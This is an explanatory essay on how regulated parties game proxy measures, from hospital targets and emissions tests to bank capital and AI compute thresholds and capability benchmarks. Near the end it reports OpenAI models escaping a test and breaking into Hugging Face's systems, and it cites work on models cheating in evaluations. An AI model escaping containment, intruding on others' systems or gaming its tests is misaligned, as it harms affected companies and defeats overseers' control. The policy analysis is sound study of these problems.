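
If the owner pays the manager £4.50 per unit for either task, he does 4.5 units of the one he finds easier and none of the other. She could fix this by paying more for the harder task, but she doesn't know which one that is. Offering a choice of two published pay schemes doesn't help, because at least one type of manager will pick the scheme that pays most for the task he finds easy.

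Now suppose she announces that she will pay £9 per unit for only one task, and will toss a coin to choose it after the work is done. The average rate is still £4.50. But a manager who does 4.5 units of one task will get either £40.50 or nothing, and he can protect himself by doing some of each. The difference between the two amounts of work becomes

*a* − *b* = ln(1.25) / (9*r*),

where *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. If *r* is 0.1, he does about 1.9 units of the easier task and 1.7 of the harder one, and earns £17 or £15. He does a little less work in total, but the plant gets both kinds.

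The coin toss helps only if the owner doesn't know which task the manager prefers, she cares enough about balance, and he dislikes risk enough. Ederer and colleagues prove that otherwise some published scheme does better, because the owner has to pay the manager extra for bearing the risk. A manager who didn't mind risk would still do 4.5 units of the easier task.

This method depends on risk aversion, which seriously limits its use against companies. A large firm whose shareholders own many other firms may see little difference between a coin toss and its average result. Individual managers are more cautious, especially when they can lose their jobs over a bad rating, as several English hospital chief executives did. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in the hospital ratings for this reason. Random weights would probably affect a hospital trust or a small firm more than a multinational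 company.

### A stricter pass mark, and some lucky failures

Every strategy so far tries to prevent gaming. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) shows that a regulator can sometimes do better by planning for it. In the paper's car emissions example, the regulator wants to approve every car that meets the legal limit and reject the rest, but the manufacturer can pay to make a car look cleaner than it is.

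Give each car a score for how far below the limit its emissions are, so that 0 is exactly legal, 2 is the cleanest car and −3 the dirtiest, with cars spread evenly in between. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Making a car look *d* points cleaner costs

1.3 × *d* / (1 + *d*),

so each further point costs less than the one before. If the pass mark is 0, even the dirtiest car can reach it for 1.3 × 3/4, or about 0.98. That is less than 1, so every car passes and the test is useless.

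Suppose the regulator raises the pass mark to 2. Manufacturers of the dirtiest cars now stop faking, but the manufacturer of a car just over the legal limit can still fake a score of 2 at a cost of 1.3 × 2/3, or about 0.87, for a net gain of 0.13. The regulator can remove this incentive by approving such a car 13 per cent of the time when the manufacturer presents its true score. Dirtier cars need a smaller chance of approval because faking their scores costs more, and cars with true scores below about −1.3 need none.

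Manufacturers of legal cars with scores between 0 and 2 fake results to reach the pass mark, and the regulator wants them to because these cars should pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". The best test depends on how hard it is to fake a result. The 1.3 in the formula varies in the table.

| Cost factor | Pass mark | Chance that a legal car passes | Chance for a car just over the limit | Chance for a car 1 point over |
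|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |

When faking is expensive, the regulator can avoid mistakes just by setting a stricter pass mark. When faking is cheap, the regulator also has to reject some legal cars, because passing them all would make faking worthwhile for makers of the dirtiest cars. If faking costs nothing, the regulator cannot learn anything from the test, and Volkswagen's case was close to this. Once the company had written the software, it could fake a better laboratory figure at almost no extra cost, though it risked discovery, so a tighter laboratory limit would have done little.

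The stricter pass mark is the more practical part of this advice, and it resembles lowering a threshold to allow for hidden stock. Setting it requires some idea of what faking costs, and it makes honest firms spend money on looking better than they need to. A law that openly approved some illegal cars by lottery would be hard to defend in public, even if it led to fewer illegal cars on the road. A less provocative version would respond to a narrow failure with something milder than a ban, such as a small fee, so that the firm has less to gain by faking.

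Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator that can see how much a firm has falsified. That regulator can issue graded results and trust each grade less as falsification rises, which makes faking partly self-defeating. This helps most where faking is cheap, so regulators there should spend money on detection before adjusting the pass mark.

### Requirements that mixing can defeat

Some requirements have a weakness that no pass mark can fix. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can see an AI system's answers but not the system itself. The regulator charges an entry fee and gives each provider a licence whose value depends on the test results. It wants providers that meet the requirement to expect a profit, and the rest to expect a loss and stay away.

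Suppose a program for diagnosing skin disease must be more than 75 per cent accurate for both younger and older patients. A provider has two programs, and both fail. For each patient, it picks one of them at random.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Lower of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Program B | 65% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| A or B at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

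The mixture meets the requirement although neither program has improved, and the regulator cannot solve this by redesigning the licence. Because the mixture is half A and half B, its expected licence value is the average of theirs. If the entry fee is 10 and the expected licence value is no more than 10 for either A or B, it is no more than 10 for the mixture. A licence that keeps out A and B therefore also keeps out the mixture. It also keeps out any honest single program that is 80 per cent accurate for both groups, because that program's results would be identical to the mixture's.

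Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can get every case right only if a system exactly at the threshold fails and any mixture of failing systems also fails. Accuracy for the worst-served group does not meet the mixture condition. A checklist on which a provider must pass every item usually doesn't either, since two systems may fail different items. In a simulation, a regulator compared a provider's results with three forbidden patterns one at a time. A provider that drew equally from all three got a licence, because the blend looked different from each of them. When the regulator tested against every possible blend of the three, the provider stayed out.

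Whether the skin program's provider is gaming the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to give every patient a decent chance of a correct diagnosis, mixing programs helps, because an older patient's chance rises from 65 per cent with program A to 80 per cent with the mixture. If it is meant to keep badly built programs out of clinics, mixing raises the score without serving that purpose. A regulator with access to the company's programs could settle the matter by testing each one separately.

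A regulator with only outside access could set a threshold for a weighted average of the groups' accuracy, because a mixture can never have a higher average than the better of its parts. But an average loses some of the protection the requirement was meant to provide. Programs A and B both average 80 per cent, so either could pass a 75 per cent threshold while misdiagnosing more than a third of one group. The regulator could instead refuse every system whose results could have come from a mixture of failing ones, but this would also turn away some good providers. The better choice depends on how likely providers are to mix systems deliberately, which Singh and colleagues' theorem does not address.

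### Averages and minimums

A regulator with several measures faces the same choice between averaging the scores and setting a minimum for each. An average is usually easier to game. Suppose a firm scores 60 on each of two safety measures and needs 70 to pass. Faking a point costs £1,000 on one measure and £10,000 on the other. If the rule uses the average, the firm can pass by faking 20 points on the cheaper measure for £20,000. If both scores must reach 70, it has to fake 10 points on each, which costs £110,000.

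Scoring firms by their minimum result is harsher on honest firms than using an average, because each extra test is another chance to fail by bad luck. If a safe firm has a 5 per cent chance of failing any one test this way, and the errors are independent, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one of five. An average lets lucky and unlucky errors cancel out. Minimums therefore suit a few reliable measures of dangers where a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another, just as good fire doors do not compensate for a leaking gas pipe. Averages suit a larger number of noisy measures of much the same thing.

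Averages can also mislead without any gaming. As Manheim points out, one school system can have a higher average score than another and still do worse for every group of pupils, if more of its pupils come from groups that score well everywhere. Publishing each group's results alongside the average exposes this.

### Bank capital rules

A regulator can also rely on a detailed measure and add a crude one as a backstop. Banking regulators tried a crude measure, then a detailed one, and now use both. They want riskier banks to have more capital, which is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who take the first losses.

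The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few categories. Most rich countries' government debt counted as riskless, home mortgages counted at 50 per cent of their value, and ordinary business loans at 100 per cent. Banks had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. A loan to a struggling company required the same capital as a loan to a solid one but paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the struggling company. Basel II, agreed in 2004, responded by letting large banks estimate their borrowers' risk with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval. A bank could then reduce its required capital by producing a lower estimate.

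In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined how German banks used this freedom. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under both systems at the same time. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual rates. Loans made under the models needed less capital than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk, and the understatement was greater at banks that gained more from it. Honest mistakes could still explain part of the understatement, particularly in a financial crisis.

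Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued for much simpler rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). They compared about 100 large banks just before the crisis. The leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets, helped predict which banks would fail, while the ratio based on risk weights did not. They also pointed out that the Basel agreements had grown from 30 pages to more than 600, giving banks many more rules to search for an advantage.

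This evidence has a weakness. Many of the banks, especially in Europe, faced no limit on their leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had no reason to manipulate it, whereas they had strong reasons to manipulate their risk weights. The comparison therefore shows that an untargeted measure outperformed a targeted one, and the leverage ratio could lose some of its accuracy once regulators began to enforce it.

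A leverage limit also brings back the problem with Basel I. If every asset needs the same capital, a bank at the limit can sell government bonds and make risky loans without raising more capital. Regulators therefore kept the risk weights and added the leverage ratio as a second test. Excluding extra buffers, Basel III requires high-quality capital of at least 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets and at least 3 per cent of total assets. The table shows both tests for a bank with £1,000 million of assets.

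| Average risk weight | Risk-based requirement | Leverage requirement | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £18m | £30m | £30m |
| 50% | £30m | £30m | £30m |
| 80% | £48m | £30m | £48m |
| 80%, reported as 20% | £12m | £30m | £30m |

The last row shows the benefit of the backstop. A bank that understates its risk by three quarters must hold £30 million instead of £12 million, although it should hold £48 million. The first two rows show the drawback. A cautious bank with an average weight of 30 per cent can move to 50 per cent without needing more capital. Above 50 per cent, the risk-based rule requires more capital than the backstop does, so the backstop encourages only limited extra risk, provided the bank reports its weights honestly.

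*The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith, 2017) found that European banks close to the leverage limit took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. This supports using a crude measure as a floor, set low enough that the detailed measure still decides most cases.

Banks have gamed the leverage ratio too. Some reported only its value on the last day of each quarter, so they cut their short-term lending for a few days and then expanded it again. The Basel Committee, which writes the agreements, criticised this practice in 2018 and later required large banks to disclose daily averages for some of these transactions. Like Volkswagen, the banks knew when they would be measured, and averaging over the quarter makes that knowledge much less useful.

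## How well does training compute identify the AI models that laws aim at?

Training compute plays much the same role in AI law as total assets do in bank regulation. It is crude, but fairly hard to fake and easy to compare. Banking supervisors use total assets alongside a more detailed measure, but most AI laws have no such measure to use alongside compute. These laws aim at models that could do very large harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

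### The thresholds in force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold to American policy by requiring developers to report models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept the threshold. The EU had already chosen a threshold of 10²⁵.

| Law | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
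|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | No test | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
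| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

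The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", but its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's law allows neither exception. If a dangerous model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, officials could not treat it as a frontier model until the legislature changed the law.

### Counting the operations

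A developer can work out training compute from the model's design, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count. The other method starts from the machines. Suppose 4,000 chips run for 60 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieves 40 per cent of that. The total is

4,000 × 5.2 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

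slightly under the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and allow an error of 30 per cent, so the true figure for this model could be on either side of the line.

The number format used in training also affects the compute count. Chips can typically do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and the laws count an operation in either format as one. If the same 4,000 chips used 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 60 days, which is over the threshold. The model would be better because it would be trained on twice as much text, but the cost of electricity and chip rental would barely change.

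Training also has several stages. The EU Act's preamble counts compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training). SB 53 counts compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data.

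Many companies modify models that others trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which might change the model's abilities a great deal, without taking on those duties.

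### A filter or a measure of risk?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the main case for these thresholds. Developers know a model's training compute early, and outsiders can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly spares small firms. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter because they did not think it measures risk well. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer had to take.

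For a filter, missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a safe one. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous. A threshold that flags 20 models, including all five, leads to 15 unnecessary sets of tests. If the threshold flags only three models, all of them dangerous, no tests are wasted, but nobody examines the other two dangerous models. This is another reason, besides discouraging evasion, to set a filter low and keep the duties it triggers light.

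Training compute is useful for choosing which models to examine, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains what should come next. A risk threshold sets how much harm is too much, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by more than some amount. A capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do, such as guide a beginner through making a virus. Risk thresholds express the goal most directly, but nobody can yet estimate those probabilities reliably. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the latter.

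A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, goes straight from compute to risk and skips the middle step. It identifies frontier models by their compute, but according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would therefore have to prove risk, which is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate.

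Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Extra compute predictably improves how well a model predicts text, but the specific abilities that will appear are much harder to forecast. Developers also improve models with better data, better instructions and access to tools, none of which needs much compute.

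Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Falcon 180B on a public ranking. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute to train, because Llama's developer used about four times as much text. By the usual formula, training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. A threshold between those figures would have covered Falcon but not Llama, the stronger model, which was released only about seven months later.

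A better example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. Pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Heim, Koessler and Hooker all reject compute as the only measure of risk, but they differ over whether it is good enough to decide which models to examine. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because a law about the largest models could miss smaller and equally dangerous ones. The next year he signed SB 53, a narrower law from the same senator (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It has the same 10²⁶ threshold. The lighter duties make the threshold easier to defend as a filter, but it still misses the same models.

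### How compute and danger come apart

Developers keep finding better algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ FLOP about 27 months later. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from about a year and a half to almost four years. This is drift, because developers want cheaper and better models and would pursue them even if no law existed.

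In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Suppose a large model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and generates 2 trillion tokens of training text. If it uses 500 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller model with 100 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the EU's method of counting, or 6 × 10²⁴ if the compute used to generate the text is left out. Both figures are below every threshold in force, although the smaller model has inherited abilities that took far more compute to create.

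Adding the large model's training compute to the total would overcorrect, since a weak model for a mobile phone would then count as a frontier model if it had learned from one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took an intermediate approach. It covered a distilled model if the original was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for each chip, the training alone in the example above would cost about $8 million, so the clause would have covered it. Most distillation is drift, because developers do it to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, but it becomes gaming when they do it to escape the rules.

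California and the EU count operations in post-training the same as those in earlier training, though post-training operations can improve a model's abilities much more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it examined improved test results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. If a developer uses 1 per cent more compute to fine-tune a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the count rises to 9.1 × 10²⁵, but on some tests the model performs as if it had been trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶.

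*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, provides another example of drift. It found that the group's index of the best models' abilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning may have contributed, but doesn't isolate its effect from those of other changes developers made in the same period.

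Training compute leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs, which can determine whether it solves a hard problem. A reasoning model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to make a thousand attempts of that length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws then in preparation assumed better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to using more computation when models run.

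The same model can be dangerous when its user can afford a lot of computing power to run it, and fairly harmless when its user can't. However, moving computation from training to use is a poor way to game a threshold, because the developer would pay for the extra computation again with every answer, so this failure comes almost entirely from drift rather than gaming.

Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to an unrelated company, which trains it with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which seems to make it a frontier model under SB 53. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. Arguably, then, California would have a frontier model with no frontier developer, which would be gaming if the two companies had planned it.

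The same wording protects a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting someone else's huge model. If California counted the original training compute toward the total of everyone who modified the model, it would close the gap but also cover thousands of small firms. An anti-avoidance clause for companies that act together would be a better remedy.

| Failure mode | Gaming or drift | Possible remedy |
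|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Drift | Lower the threshold from time to time |
| Distillation | Mostly drift | Cover distilled models above a certain cost |
| Post-training | Drift | Test the finished model again after large changes |
| Computation when the model runs | Drift | Test the model with a generous budget for each answer |
| Splitting the work | Gaming | Combine the compute of companies that act together |

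Four of the five reasons compute has become a worse proxy have little to do with evasion, which is unusual among the proxies that regulators use. English hospitals met their targets partly by altering records, whereas AI developers have made compute a worse proxy mostly by getting better at building models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes post-training, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's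 Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If both figures are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP clearly covers GPT-6 Astra but misses some of a competitor's frontier models.

The comparison is uncertain because McCandlish reported on Anthropic's own models, while Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's from outside, and such estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, commented under backslashN's post that he had put some of the Claude Opus models at 3 × 10²⁶. If McCandlish was including those models, as Nesov now thinks likely, his estimate was more than three times too high. Nesov also noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶.

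The disclosure undermines the current threshold more than it undermines Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter. The threshold fails as a first filter because it misses some of the best models in the world, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators to update thresholds, and a lower one might work again for a while. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research, but wants regulators to look also at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, gives Anthropic's figures for another candidate measure, pretraining loss.

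The disclosure supports Hooker's objection more directly, but it does not support Hooker's proposed remedy. Hooker suggested replacing fixed thresholds with ones that move with the industry, for example by covering the models trained with the most compute each year. Such a threshold would have risen with OpenAI's largest training runs and missed even more of the efficient models.

There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models under 10²⁶ operations to avoid regulation. It had supported SB 53, calling 10²⁶ a starting point, and since June 2026 it had been asking for a lower threshold. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a threshold that covered more of its own models.

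In California, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations. But it does not have to publish a report for a new model below that threshold, and an incident involving that model may not count as one involving a frontier model.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish argued that the incident fell outside regulation because the law relied on the compute threshold alone, IT之家 reports. The compute threshold is probably not the whole explanation. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho relates, and SB 53 generally treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lowering the compute threshold would not have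 changed that. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion, that agreements between countries to monitor large computing clusters may fail if dangerous models no longer need such clusters. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. By Nesov's guess, one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶, and methods discovered since then would cut that to about 10²⁶. A monitor watching for runs of that size would still see it, but has less room for error than it had a year earlier.

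### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's. Anthropic gives the same reason that McCandlish gave in the disclosure, which is that a threshold of 10²⁶ now misses capable models. McCandlish added that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently, and called this greater effect reasonable.

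David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ used to train leading models, and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

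McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first of these points. The figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but some frontier Claude models used less than 10²⁶, so they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold margin is not excessive for a first filter, since better algorithms can close it in two or three years.

The point about cost is stronger. A chip that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $3.5 million after five years. A fixed threshold will therefore catch more and more firms, as Sacks predicted. Anthropic would have more models covered than its competitors, but that does not help these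 firms, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for a compliance department, while a start-up with 30 employees may have to hire its first lawyer.

A company-size test would answer much of this objection. IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as applying to the models of large AI developers, which implies such a test. Whether it works depends on how it measures size. California and New York use revenue, while SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, uses research spending. The bill would limit how much of their compute the largest developers may devote to AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year.

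| Company that has trained a model above 10²⁵ | Compute only | With revenue over $500 million | With research spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, spending $30 million on research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue, spending $50 million on research | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product, spending $1.5 billion of investors' money on research | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
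| Leading AI company | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The revenue test exempts the start-up, but it gets the two middle cases wrong if the purpose is to regulate the firms at the frontier. The third row is realistic, since investors have put billions of dollars into AI laboratories that had nothing to sell. A research spending test classifies all four correctly. A firm spending $1.1 billion could easily relabel enough expenses to fall below the threshold, but a firm spending $10 billion would have to relabel nine tenths of its research, and its auditors would probably notice.

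Neither test helps with a small firm that has a dangerous model, the case that worried Bommasani and colleagues. If better algorithms and distillation keep making capable models cheaper, there will be more such firms, and a size test will exempt them just as the lower compute threshold begins to cover them.

Legislators could avoid choosing between these errors by attaching different duties to different tests. They could require anyone who trains a model above 10²⁵ to notify the regulator and run a short set of standard tests, which might cost a start-up tens of thousands of dollars. Audits and full safety frameworks could apply only to large developers and to small ones whose models did alarmingly well on the tests. SB 53 already divides its duties by company size, but it doesn't add duties for small developers based on test results. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a second bill,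 AB 1, would lower the Act's compute threshold to 10²⁵ and place outside evaluators inside companies. The bill follows a state review that recommended independent testing throughout a model's training and use, as summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). With such testing, the compute threshold would only have to identify which models should be tested, not which are dangerous.

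## Can tests of what a model can do decide which rules apply to it?

If training compute only picks out the models worth testing, the tests have to show which of those models are dangerous. A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks a model can complete. Researchers call a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method a benchmark. These tests measure what the laws are about much more directly than compute does, since a model that breaks into a computer during a test can probably break into one elsewhere. But a test may not measure the ability it is named after, and both developers and models can affect the score.

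### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea from the social sciences to computer systems. One example is software that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The providers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients who were just as ill. In one system, Black patients made up only 18 per cent of those selected.

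Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and needs supporting argument. Four of the seven aspects of validity they describe are especially useful for judging a capability test: content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a hacking test in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by attacking the system as a hacker would. Suppose a law used the share of flags found as a proxy for whether a model could help someone do serious damage by hacking.

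**Content validity** is how fully the test covers the concept. Finding flags requires skills such as analysing compiled software and exploiting its flaws. A real attacker may also have to trick an employee into revealing a password, or stay hidden from the system's defenders for weeks. A test that leaves these out will overrate a model that any competent defender would catch, and underrate one that is bad with software but very good at deceiving employees.

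**Convergent validity** is agreement with other measurements of the same thing. A model that finds most of the flags should also do well when experts ask it to look for flaws in real software. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement means little if nobody has validated the other measurement either. Systems that predict reoffending from arrest records tend to agree with each other, but they all miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two flag tests that both left out defenders could agree in the same way.

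**Discriminant validity** means that a test's scores don't correlate strongly with things the test isn't meant to measure. If models' flag scores correlated more strongly with their skill at formatting answers than with their results on other hacking tests, the test would be measuring the wrong skill.

**Predictive validity** is whether the score predicts something outside the test, such as how many serious flaws users later find with the model's help. This check is impossible for the worst harms, because there is no record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks to compare with the scores. A regulator has to check the test against milder outcomes and hope the relationship holds at the extreme, where proxies are often least reliable.

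Researchers can put numbers on convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the latent factor model the simplest mathematical way to do it. In its basic form,

score = loading × ability + error,

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If scores and ability both have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Two hacking tests with loadings of 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.64. If one of them instead had a correlation of 0.3 with the other hacking test and 0.85 with a reading test, it would probably be a reading test in disguise.

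### What existing benchmarks measure

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks often didn't distinguish between the abilities they were supposed to measure. Tests of reasoning, for example, often agreed as closely with tests of other abilities as with each other. One measure of social bias, the accuracy score on a benchmark called BBQ, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. That accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

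Two benchmarks may define safety in different but sensible ways, so weak agreement between them does not prove that either is bad. Weak agreement would still be a serious problem for a law that required good results on "a recognised safety benchmark", because each developer could choose the benchmark that suited its model. Desai and colleagues used only tests with a single question and answer, so their results may not apply to longer tasks such as finding flags.

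A larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examined how researchers build benchmarks. It began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

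| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| Reported error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Even when a paper defined its concept, the definition was open to dispute in 47.8 per cent of cases. "Harmlessness" is a typical example of such a concept. The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also excluded tests that companies published without peer review, so its findings may not apply well to the tests that developers use for dangerous abilities.

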